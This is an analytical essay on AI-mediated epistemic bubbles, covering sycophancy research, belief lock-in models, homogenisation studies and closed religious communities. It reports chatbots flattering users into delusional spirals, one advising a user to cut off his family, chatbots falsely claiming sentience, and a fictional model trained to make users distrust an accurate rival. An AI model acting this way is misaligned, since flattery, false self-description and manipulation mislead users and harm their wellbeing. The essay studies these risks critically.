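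Five equally strong pieces of contrary evidence would bring her from 98 per cent back to 60, so her belief is not yet fixed. But high confidence also affects whom she trusts. Suppose she meets a stranger who she thinks is equally likely to be a good guide (right nine times in ten) or a useless one (right half the time). He tells her the additive is safe. If she was at 60 per cent, her estimate of the chance that he is a good guide falls from 50 to 46 per cent. If she was at 98 per cent, it falls to 19 per cent, because she now thinks he is much more likely to be wrong than she is. She will then give little weight to anything else he says. In this way, an epistemic bubble could turn into something like an echo chamber even if nobody tells her to distrust outsiders.

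### What happens to a perfectly rational user

The user does not have to reason badly for this to happen. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* considers an AI that picks examples as though the user's current guess were true. It includes a proof that if she treats them as a fair sample of the world, she grows more confident in the guess, but the average belief across many such users does not change. Suppose a thousand people are each 60 per cent confident of something, and the chance that each person voices that view, rather than its opposite, always matches their current confidence in it. In the long run, about 600 will be nearly certain of it and 400 nearly certain of the opposite.

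In the same paper's number experiment, people tried to find a hidden rule, which was that all three numbers were even. The first example was 2-4-6. If someone guessed "numbers rising by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule and so would not reveal the mistake. Only 5.9 per cent of people who used the default chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random even numbers. The latter group's confidence also fell by an average of 57 points on a 100-point scale, so the more informative examples were probably less pleasant to receive. This was an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and people may handle their political or religious beliefs differently.

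In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated whole conversations to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases.

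In one of their examples, a simulated user starts out 50 per cent confident that vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round she voices one view or the other, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot has two relevant facts and makes a claim about one of them. Each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth, so a claim she accepts multiplies her odds on the view it supports by 1.5. With probability π the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the view she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. She updates her belief perfectly, except that she assumes the chatbot is always impartial. The researchers called a spiral "catastrophic" if she became 99 per cent sure of the false view within 100 rounds, which takes 12 more claims on that side than on the other.

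Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1 per cent ended in a catastrophic spiral. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached 50 per cent at π = 1, where the chatbot always echoes the user and her first stated opinion largely decides the outcome. A chatbot that made random false claims caused fewer spirals than one that made agreeable false claims, so agreement itself adds to the risk. As a rough guide to real systems, they cite an earlier estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

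They then tried two remedies. The first restricted the chatbot to true facts. This reduced the number of spirals, but the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention, and the rate stayed significantly above that of an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1. The second warned the user that the chatbot might flatter her but didn't tell her how often, so she had to work that out along with the question about vaccines.

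The warning made spirals much rarer. Above about π = 0.6, they became rarer still as sycophancy increased, because the user noticed the flattery and stopped listening. But between π = 0.1 and 0.5, a warned user was still significantly more likely to spiral than one with an impartial chatbot, because the chatbot was informative often enough to deserve some trust. Combining the remedies still left some risk from π = 0.2 upwards. A warned user was more vulnerable to a truthful sycophant than to a lying one, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Developers who eliminate false claims but not flattery would be building a truthful sycophant.

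The simulated user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot. Most people today also have doctors and newspapers, but relying only on a chatbot is close to the definition of an AI-mediated bubble, so the model is more informative about a future of such bubbles than about current use. The user also starts at 50 per cent, and spirals are less common if she starts closer to the truth. In a later extension of the model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a user's opinion has two stable states, one of them delusional, and may switch between them, so even a settled delusion need not be permanent.

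Records of real spirals are consistent with such a loop but cannot establish it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were both much more common in longer conversations. Long conversations may encourage this kind of talk, or people may keep talking because of it. The researchers chose these 19 people because they reported harm, so the logs do not measure how often spirals happen.

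Checking answers could protect users, but people naturally check the surprising ones most, which may encourage sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is on their subject. If users check surprising answers much more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what they already believe. If they check all answers at the same rate, it does best by exaggerating, which pushes answers away from what they believe. No pattern of checking makes truthful answers the company's best policy. The result is purely theoretical, but it suggests that sycophancy could survive even if developers stopped training models on users' approval.

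### When everyone shares one AI

The same double-counting can happen across a whole population, because people learn from AI models and developers train the models on what people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a population permanently convinced of something false. They use "lock-in" to mean the entrenchment of a belief, which is narrower than the lock-in of a whole society.

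In one mathematical model, many users try to estimate the same quantity. Each makes her own imperfect observations and consults the same AI, which pools everyone's current beliefs and reports the result. She treats the report as independent evidence, although her own opinion went into it, so she counts that opinion twice. The AI then pools these overconfident beliefs and reports back again.

The outcome depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. There are N − 1 users and one AI. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as her own belief. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, everybody eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, everybody becomes confident in a wrong answer, because the recycled evidence grows exponentially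 while real observations arrive one at a time, so early errors outweigh everything that comes later. With 100 users, the number is above 1 if both weights are slightly more than 0.1.

The threshold is so low because the assumptions are strong. The AI's only information is what its users believe, and nobody corrects for the double-counting, however absurdly confident everyone becomes. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of human opinion would work against a belief becoming fixed, and that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

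They also suggest that personalising the AI would only shrink the echo chamber to a single person, who could still get locked in. But by their own formula, lock-in is harder with only one user. The condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so either the user or the AI must trust the other more than itself. A thoroughly sycophantic assistant might meet this condition because it defers to its user on everything, but an ordinary one probably wouldn't.

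Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on four questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One question was whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model summarised everyone's opinions, and the simulated people then revised theirs. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the scale. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no outside evidence. Simple averaging would have left an evenly split group near the middle, so the drift to an extreme probably came from how this particular model summarises and revises opinions, and real people might behave differently.

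### Did new versions of ChatGPT narrow what people wrote?

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real life using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year through a copy of the ChatGPT site. They extracted the concepts from users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused mainly on concepts about morality, politics or religion. Then they checked whether the trend in diversity changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden change in the trend suggests that the switch affected diversity.

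On their main measure, the trend bent downwards after all three switches in the data. Over the whole year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users to see whether the same individuals changed. Among these users, diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall on the main measure narrowly missed significance. If the new versions had no effect, a result at least this strong would appear about 7 per cent of the time.

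The hypothesis requires that users' opinions shape the next version of a model, that the new version narrows what users think, and that developers then train a later version on the narrower opinions. The WildChat result is evidence only about whether new versions narrow users' ideas. A version that gave more uniform answers would produce the same bend even if its developers had never trained it on users' messages, and so would a version that attracted people with different purposes. The result also rests on only three switches, and anything else that happened around those dates could have caused the bend.

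People could also write about a narrower range of moral questions and still disagree about them as much as ever. The data don't show that anyone's beliefs became false or hard to change. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". They suggest an experiment in which a browser extension alters chatbots' replies for randomly chosen users. So far, the finding is modest evidence that new models affect what people write to them, and very weak evidence that a feedback loop is fixing beliefs in place.

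### Will AI make people more alike or drive them apart?

People who use the same AI should come to hold more similar views, but their views should diverge if they use millions of sycophantic ones. There is evidence for both effects, but more for convergence.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeated each request 50 times per model, and scored how similar the answers were. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

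In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When they compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 per cent also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, though nobody had measured how similar people's own answers would be. In the researchers' own test, 80.5 per cent of metaphors for time still involved a river. But they could reliably get more varied answers just by changing the prompt, so some of the sameness is a default that users can change.

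AI also makes people's writing more alike, at least while they are using it. An early experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), found that essays became more similar when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback, although the sentences people contributed themselves did not. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a review of 19 studies found a small but statistically significant homogenising effect.

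AI can alter an essay's argument as well as its style. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70 per cent more common among people who relied heavily on a language model. However, participants chose how much to use it, and perhaps the undecided ones used it more. The second part of the study avoids this problem by having three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the essays substantially and all in the same direction, whereas the students' own revisions had been slight and varied. Even when told only to correct the grammar, the models significantly altered the meaning.

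John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reported in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026) that every chatbot he tested nudged people from extreme political positions towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok steered conversations to the centre-right, while he labelled ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek centre-left. UnHerd (2026) sharply criticised his methods, and Brady and Finkel dispute his conclusion in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. If he is right, people may end up in a few large camps according to which product they use, rather than in millions of personalised bubbles.

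Evidence for fragmentation is thinner. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility of "innumerable dyadic bubbles", each consisting of one person and one AI with their own standards for what to believe. This is a conjecture, and its best support is the finding by Jain and colleagues that models slant political explanations towards a user's views once they can infer those views. How much of this already happens in everyday use "remains an open and important question", according to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025).

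The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different situations. Jiang and colleagues' models had no information about the person asking, so each could only give its standard answer. In studies of sycophancy, the model has information about what the user thinks. Whether an AI pulls users towards a common view or towards the views they already hold therefore depends on how much of its answer is standard and how much comes from the user.

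Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this for writing style. Each author's style settles at a mixture of the style she prefers and the AI's, with a weight of λ on the AI's. If two authors share an AI, and one prefers to use a construction in 20 per cent of her sentences and the other in 80 per cent, they end up 30 points apart instead of 60 when λ is 0.5 for both, and only 6 points apart when it is 0.9. Retraining the shared AI on their writing changes the style they converge towards, but not the distance left between them. Differences can survive if each author has an AI that adapts to her.

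Personalisation can preserve differences of opinion, but it isn't enough on its own to widen them. Suppose a user's opinion is at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she moves a tenth of the way towards whatever her assistant tells her. A standard answer of 50 takes her to 68. An answer tailored halfway to her view, at 60, takes her to 69, so she still converges with everyone else, but more slowly. An assistant that matches her view exactly leaves her at 70. To move her above 70, it has to go beyond her own view, for example by giving her one-sided facts that are new to her. If it only matches her view but she mistakes its agreement for independent support, she stays at 70 and becomes surer of it, as in the odds example.

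Convergence is likely to dominate if people use a few similar models, mostly ask questions that don't reveal their opinions, and are rewarded at school or work for standard answers. Fragmentation becomes more likely if assistants remember their users, compete on how agreeable they are, and discuss claims that are hard to check. Both can happen to the same person. For example, her emails could come to sound like everyone else's while she grows more certain that her sister has wronged her.

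The people around a user may also affect how much influence an AI has. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements. Giving the AI a profile of the person it was talking to increased its influence when it agreed or disagreed with them, but not when it was neutral. A neutral AI had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, presumably because nobody else offered a different view. A neutral assistant might therefore do the most good in the groups that most resemble bubbles, if their members were willing to use one. But all the participants were language models, and the researchers present the results as hypotheses to test on people.

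Convergence may not bring people closer to the truth. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared AI to a standard model in which people repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to. The AI learns from the population's beliefs and gives people back a summary. Everyone eventually agrees, but the consensus can be further from the truth than it would have been without the AI. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve on having no AI, but only if it updates slowly enough. An AI that updates too quickly absorbs opinions it has only just shaped. Separate AIs, each trained on a particular community or topic, improve learning in every version of the model, because an error in one doesn't automatically spread to the others. Private assistants that all ran on one company's model would lack that protection.

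## Would such bubbles last, and do they need to?

A bubble can make its members very sure of something and still break up within a few years. To affect the far future, it must either last for many generations or exist while people make irreversible choices. Religious communities have long tried to shut out the outside world, and their record is the best evidence of how long isolation lasts without AI.

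### What used to open closed communities

Keeping children away from mainstream culture takes work. Parents have to vet books, films and websites, find an alternative textbook for each subject, and live near enough families who feel the same way. The substitutes they offer are often worse, because a small community has few gifted novelists or film-makers. When the children grow up, they meet the wider world and sometimes leave. Those who stay may relax the rules after the people who made them die.

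Isolation also costs money. The Haredim, Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, have schools for boys that concentrate on religious texts. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) reports that only 16 per cent of Haredi boys take any of the national school-leaving exams, and that Haredi employees earn 56 per cent as much as other Jewish workers. But the same schooling makes it risky to leave. According to Tercatin, in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious*, 58 per cent of men who have left the community work in low-skilled jobs, compared with 33 per cent of current Haredi men. Lack of money can push people out of a closed community or keep them in it.

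### A homeschool group in the year 3000

In one scenario, advanced AI weakens all of these pressures at once. It deliberately leaves out the disasters people usually fear, so neither AI systems nor any small group of humans seizes power. Governments tax AI companies and share out the money, so nobody needs a job. No government settles how far an AI may help people protect their beliefs. The rules stay much like today's, and the law neither forces assistants to present other views nor gives people complete freedom to seal themselves off.

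Even so, the outside world becomes frightening. AI systems produce media that are extremely good at holding attention, and social movements use AI to test new versions of their message very quickly. Today, swindlers find it worthwhile to study only the very rich at length. Once AI labour is cheap, it will be worthwhile to study everyone, and a stranger who flirts with you may be following a plan that an AI spent the equivalent of years preparing. Parents have good reason to want to shield their children from all this.

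Around the time AI can automate AI research, a pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. It replies that members who use AI to defend their faith will grow more faithful, and that the others will lose their faith. He asks for advice, and the AI offers content filters, lessons that prepare young people to resist doubt, and a monitoring system. Some of the congregation adopt them and keep their faith through the upheaval that follows. In the year 3000, a Christian homeschool group still meets every Wednesday and teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

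| What used to open communities | What AI provides in the scenario | What the community would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The labour of filtering | Software that reads every message and alerts parents to worrying patterns | Children who never find a way round it |
| Inferior substitutes | Thousands of gripping novels that share the community's values, and an excellent calculus tutor that never mentions evolution | A supplier willing to provide these for as long as the community lasts |
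| Lost income | A public income for everyone, and an AI that deals with outside institutions | Outsiders who go on paying |
| Children leaving | Help timed to the moment when a child starts to doubt | Almost every child staying, generation after generation |
| Death | Medicine that stops ageing, so the founders stay in charge | Founders who never change their minds |

Some evidence already supports the point about income. The number of Haredi men in full-time religious study rose by 83 per cent between 2013 and 2023, and Cahaner and Malach think more generous state support was the likely cause. They also think this support halted the movement of Haredi men into work, which had been rapid before 2015. The share with jobs was 52 per cent a decade ago and is 54 per cent now.

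However, a public income would support people who leave as well as those who stay. The former Haredi men in low-skilled jobs would no longer need those jobs, and an AI tutor could teach them what their schools left out. The scenario is persuasive about how easy isolation could become, but it barely covers how easy leaving could become. The congregation would also depend on a technology that outsiders build and can alter, a weakness the Amish avoid by farming with horses.

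### Who leaves, and what changes among those who stay

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, avoid cars, smartphones and higher education. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their number at 421,200, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Their families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as adults.

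Fewer young Amish people leave the church than in the past, at least in the settlements that researchers have studied over time. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used a church directory to trace 3,768 grown children from one settlement in northeast Ohio. About 30 per cent of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left, compared with about 5 per cent of those born between 1958 and 1967. A few of the younger group may have left later, but most people who leave do so as young adults. During the same period, many of the men moved from farms to factories and building sites, and the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31 per cent in 1973 to 17 per cent in 1993. So fewer young people left even though they were seeing more of the outside world.

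Strictness seems to help a community keep its children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that in Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 per cent of their children, the Old Order 86 per cent and the more relaxed New Order 60 per cent.

The Haredi record also suggests that closing a community keeps people in it. Tercatin reports a study by Out for Change, which helps people who leave. Among Israelis who grew up Haredi, about 13 per cent of those born between 1957 and 1961 no longer call themselves Haredi. The rate was about 7.5 per cent for those born over the next two decades, and the organisation's head of research, Adar Anisman, attributes the fall to Haredi society becoming more closed from the 1970s. The rate then rose to 12.5 per cent for those born between 1997 and 2001. The internet may be part of the reason, since regular use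 among Haredi adults went from 28 per cent in 2008 to 69 per cent in 2024, but women's education and work also changed greatly in those years.

These figures suggest that isolation helps a community keep its members, but isn't the only thing that does. A young Amish man who works in a factory knows how other Americans live, but he also knows that if he doesn't join the church, he will see less of his family and can expect less help from them. An information filter doesn't strengthen such ties, and a child whose closest companion is an AI might have fewer of them to lose.

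Large families make it easy to overlook how many people these communities lose. If every couple raises five children and 15 per cent of them leave, the next generation is still about twice the size of the last (2.5 × 0.85 ≈ 2.1). With two children per couple and no converts, the same loss rate would reduce a community of 1,000 to one or two people after 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years. At the Andy Weaver group's loss rate of 3 per cent, about 300 would remain, and at 1 per cent, about 670. So unless its founders could live indefinitely, an AI-guarded community with families of ordinary size would have to retain a larger share of its children than even the strictest Amish do to avoid a large decline.

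A community can also survive while its beliefs and customs change. Factory work would once have been grounds for excommunication among the Amish whom Greksa and Korbin studied. The share of Haredi girls who take at least one school-leaving exam rose from 31 to 77 per cent in 14 years. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, found that enrolment in state-run Haredi primary schools grew from 1,322 pupils in 2014 to 23,918 in 2026, or from 0.6 to 7.8 per cent of Haredi primary pupils. They attribute this mainly to economic pressure and doubt that it reflects deep ideological change. If they are right, a Haredi community with a guaranteed income might have changed less.

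Other changes begin inside the community. Yehuda Moses belonged to the Belz Hasidic community and had grown up believing that prayer alone could cure illness. When he was 25, he criticised a plan to raise money for a new synagogue from members who had little to spare, and the grand rabbi excommunicated him. "I began to wonder how people considered righteous could do such harmful things," he told Tercatin. A perfect filter on outside information would not have prevented his doubts, because everything he objected to happened within the community. It then took him more than two decades to become fully secular. Two-thirds of former Haredim still call themselves religious or traditional-religious, so beliefs can outlast the bubble in which people acquired them.

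### Could insular groups outgrow everyone else?

In his 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that closed religious groups could matter simply by growing. Religious people have more children than secular people, and fundamentalists have the most. If most of those children also stay in the group, the fundamentalist share of the population must rise.

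He was right about the birth rates, but many of the groups he discussed have since grown more slowly than he expected. One projection he cited had the Mormons reaching 63 million by 2080 if they grew by 30 per cent a decade. By their church's own count, they grew by 18 per cent between 2010 and 2020, from 14.1 to 16.7 million. In the United States as a whole, the share of people with no religion rose. In France, religious families have had more children than secular ones for about two centuries, yet the country has become much more secular.

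The Amish and the Haredim are the clearest exceptions. Regev and Miletzky calculate that the Haredi population would grow by 3.85 per cent a year if nobody left or joined, and that it actually grows by 3.45 per cent. At those rates, leaving delays each doubling of the population by only about two years, from 18 to 20. But Haredi women now have 6.2 children on average, the lowest figure in 40 years. Regev and Miletzky therefore expect Haredim to make up 18 to 23 per cent of Israelis in 2065, well below the official projection of 32 per cent. An Israel Democracy Institute study, described by Tercatin in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, projects faster growth, with Haredim reaching nearly a quarter of the population by 2050. The two research groups also differ on how many Haredim there are today (1.31 or 1.45 million), so long-range forecasts deserve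 some caution.

In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, the economist Robin Hanson says he expects falling birth rates to shrink the world's population and economy until innovation almost stops. Groups like the Amish would suffer least, because they never relied on innovation or a large economy, and they would eventually replace everyone else by having more children. Hanson thinks the decisive trait is insularity, since a group that mixes with world culture soon starts having families as small as everyone else's. He advises people who value parts of modern civilisation to start working out which parts these groups might want to keep.

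The Amish double about every 20 years, and at that rate they would outnumber today's US population in just under two centuries. Last year, though, they grew by only 2.5 per cent, which would double their numbers in 28 years. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that 300 million people cannot live in small rural communities, so the Amish would have to either have fewer children or move to cities, where they would meet the mainstream culture. The Ohio settlement suggests that wage labour is a partial answer. An Amish farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, while a wage labourer needs only 2 to 4 for the family's horses, and fewer people left the church there as wage labour spread.

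Hanson makes an exception for a future in which people build AI with fully general abilities or stop ageing. Those are the conditions under which the homeschool group lasts until the year 3000. His argument that closed groups win because technology stalls therefore lends little support to a scenario in which the homeschoolers survive because technology advances. Growth through births is also slow, so if AI transforms the world within a couple of decades, today's birth rates will have had little time to matter.

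### How a belief could last indefinitely

MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence that history is a poor guide to how long values can last. Past rulers and believers died, and they could not fix their successors' values or build institutions that would reliably follow their wishes after their deaths. He thinks AI with human-level general abilities (AGI) could lead to technologies that remove each of these limits.

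The simplest of these is a very long life. If people stop ageing, or copy their minds into computers, those who hold power when this becomes possible could still hold it thousands of years later. People who choose to die could instead design their successors, by choosing the preferences of the AI systems they build and perhaps eventually those of their own children. The physicist Max Planck thought science usually advances because an older generation dies and a new one grows up with better ideas. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way, in which case designing the next generation could end it.

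People may also learn to edit their own minds. A believer could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence could ever change his mind, and others might do the same under social pressure to prove their loyalty. Someone who made himself want to obey a particular teacher, and want to keep wanting it, would have no motive to reverse the change. Such edits would close people's minds far more completely than a filter or a flattering assistant could.

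The last of these technologies is an institution run by AGI. Its founders would train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. They would put the AGI in charge of the police and the army, and store copies of it in several places in case one was destroyed. Systems that keep learning may drift from their original goals, so the founders would arrange to reload the original periodically and have it check the versions in use. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. A congregation could preserve a creed in much the same way, although without an army it could only enforce the creed on people who stayed.

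None of these technologies has to be ready at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a short period of control makes a longer one possible. For example, a world government that is very likely to last 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40.

As a rough calculation, a community with a 10 per cent chance of opening up in any given decade has about one chance in 38,000 of staying closed for a thousand years (0.9¹⁰⁰). Suppose instead that each period it stays closed lets it secure another twice as long, always with a 90 per cent chance of success. Seven periods, starting with one of 10 years, then cover 1,270 years, and it has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of staying closed throughout. For a bubble to last, its defences must keep improving faster than whatever threatens to open it. A world government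 might manage this by suppressing its rivals, but a congregation has no control over the persuasive technology outside it, which would also be improving.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, so he thinks much of what is now open will be settled by 2100. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction and AI takeover, so those other causes would account for more than a sixth of today's variance. The estimate is a personal judgement that also covers dictatorship and the settlement of space, and he gives no separate figure for information bubbles. At most, it gives a reason to think that values people hold this century could persist.

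### What might pull people back to the facts

False beliefs about the world should be harder to preserve than values, because they cause failures. A farmer who is wrong about the soil loses crops, and a company that misreads its customers loses them to a competitor. An AI that gave bad practical advice would presumably lose users. People could also bet against one another's beliefs, which would make errors expensive even for people who never had to act on them.

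Gooen (2025) imagines how this might work out in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction. In the story, by 2028, Trump's supporters use a reasoning model called DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle use a third. Some academics and hedge funds prefer a fourth model that is more accurate than these, but also slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Few other people care about its accuracy, and DR-MAGA becomes very good at making its users distrust the more accurate model.

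Users then let their models bet on their behalf. The accurate model wins at first, and its supporters make a fair amount of money, but its advantage shrinks as all the models come to agree on precise questions about the near future. Instead of adopting the winner's outlook, the losing models develop worldviews that are extremely hard to test, or in which the bets are invalid or unimportant. People's decisions about the next few months become very good, while their larger beliefs drift further apart. The models then compete for the remaining undecided people, since winning them over costs less than converting committed believers. Eventually most people, including most of those with significant resources, rely permanently on a single model.

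Real communities already show something like this division. *Amish fertility in the United States* notes that the Amish take part in the market economy and use modern medicine but refuse mass media and smartphones. They have largely accepted outsiders' knowledge where it visibly works, but they have kept their religion despite two centuries of practical success by people of other faiths and none. Beliefs about the age of the Earth fall somewhere in between. Scientists can test them, but a homeschooling family can be wrong by a factor of several hundred thousand and never suffer for it.

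AI may also widen the range of false beliefs that people can hold without practical consequences. A farmer who does his own farming needs to understand the soil. But if an AI runs the farm correctly and tells its owner that prayer produced the harvest, he can believe anything about soil without going hungry. The AI would still have to get the facts right, but the owner would no longer experience the practical failures that used to correct people's mistakes.

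Rival AIs could still draw people out of their bubbles. Conversations with chatbots have weakened some people's belief in conspiracy theories, so an accurate model might win over many users if they were willing to talk to it. Gooen leaves open how large an advantage honesty will give an AI. That probably depends on whether people try the honest model before they learn to distrust it, and a child who grows up with one assistant may learn to distrust it first.

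### A short bubble at the wrong time

Suppose that widespread bubbles last only ten years, that there is a 40 per cent chance of people facing an irreversible choice in that time, and that the bubbles raise the chance of getting it badly wrong from 30 to 33 per cent. They would then add 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a permanent mistake (0.4 × 3). These numbers are only illustrative, but a bubble that coincides with an irreversible choice can do permanent harm even if it lasts less than a generation.

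Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, published in April 2026, argues in detail that the next few years could be such a period. It concerns the time before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that decades of progress happen in a few years or less. People would then have to decide, with whatever ability to reason they had at the time, how to manage AI systems with the wrong goals, whether to grant AI systems rights, and how to divide the resources of space.

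That ability tends to reinforce itself, according to Forethought. People with good information and good tools for thinking can recognise better ones, as in the Scientific Revolution, but people with bad tools have trouble telling what would help. Forethought's examples of the latter are cults that make members cut off sceptical relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as proof of a conspiracy.

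AI adds two feedback loops. In the first, inaccuracies pass from each generation of models to the next through the training data. This is much like the loop that Qiu and colleagues looked for, and the evidence for it is still weak. The second works through the market, because people learn what to expect from an AI by using early assistants, and their expectations influence what companies can sell later. If the first popular assistants flatter their users, people may think a blunter competitor is faulty. The market loop seems more plausible in the short run, because people in experiments often preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

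Forethought also describes forces that work against such spirals, and explains why AI might weaken them. Distorting what a whole society believes has always required many willing helpers, and worse distortions provoked more opposition, but AI can replace the helpers. People who lose trust in their sources also invent new ways to check claims, but AI may change their surroundings faster than they can adapt. There is also a limit to how wrong people can become, because they are only so suggestible and can usually compare what they hear with reality or with what other communities say. Closed bubbles would make both comparisons harder.

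The same forces also limit improvement. When people can already find out what is true, they have little reason to guard against decline, and liars become subtler as their audiences become harder to fool. Forethought thinks AI could make it much easier to keep pushing people's understanding in either direction, and considers it "decently likely" that this understanding becomes much better or much worse than it has ever been. It gives no probability for either outcome. It also suggests that some helpful tools inherently favour the honest side, such as software that traces where a claim came from, because a claim's origin is hard to fake.

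In the bad scenario, withdrawal comes fairly late. Persuasive but unreliable AI content, some of it malicious, spreads until people can no longer work out what is going on. They then retreat into AI-mediated bubbles, which make the confusion worse. In that case, just opening the bubbles would return people to the conditions they had fled.

Bubbles could damage institutions even if none of them chose a biased system. In another of Forethought's sketches, a government department or company is slow to adopt AI filters but has no authority over what its employees use at home. People's bubbles tend to resemble those of their colleagues, so staff arrive at work with similar distortions, which then distort the institution's view of the world. Regulators react too slowly to stop it. In this sketch, the bubbles cause damage because they are correlated, even though they are neither sealed nor especially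 long-lasting.

A bad decade does less harm if people can postpone or revise what they decide in it. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes making the largest choices provisional. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month, then extend the pause if a month proved too short. Or a worldwide convention might write a temporary constitution that lasted a year, then negotiate again. A little reflection could persuade people that they need more. One commenter, Jacob Watts, replied that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could itself be a gradual slide into lock-in. Bubbles would add a further difficulty, because someone whose assistant keeps telling her she is right will see little need for more time to reflect.

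Forethought leaves open whose reasoning has to be good for the outcome to be good. If most people need to understand what is happening, widespread bubbles would be dangerous even if every expert stayed out of them. If the outcome depends mainly on a few exceptionally clear thinkers in the right positions, millions of people could withdraw without affecting the decisive choices.

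## Would people inside bubbles still influence institutions?

People who withdraw usually lose influence over others. Maya no longer hears what worries her neighbours, so she is unlikely to join a campaign, stand for the local council or write to a newspaper. If millions lived as she does, those who still followed public affairs would make the decisions. Bubbles would then be sad for the people inside them but would hardly affect the far future. They might even improve public decisions, since some badly informed people would have left politics.

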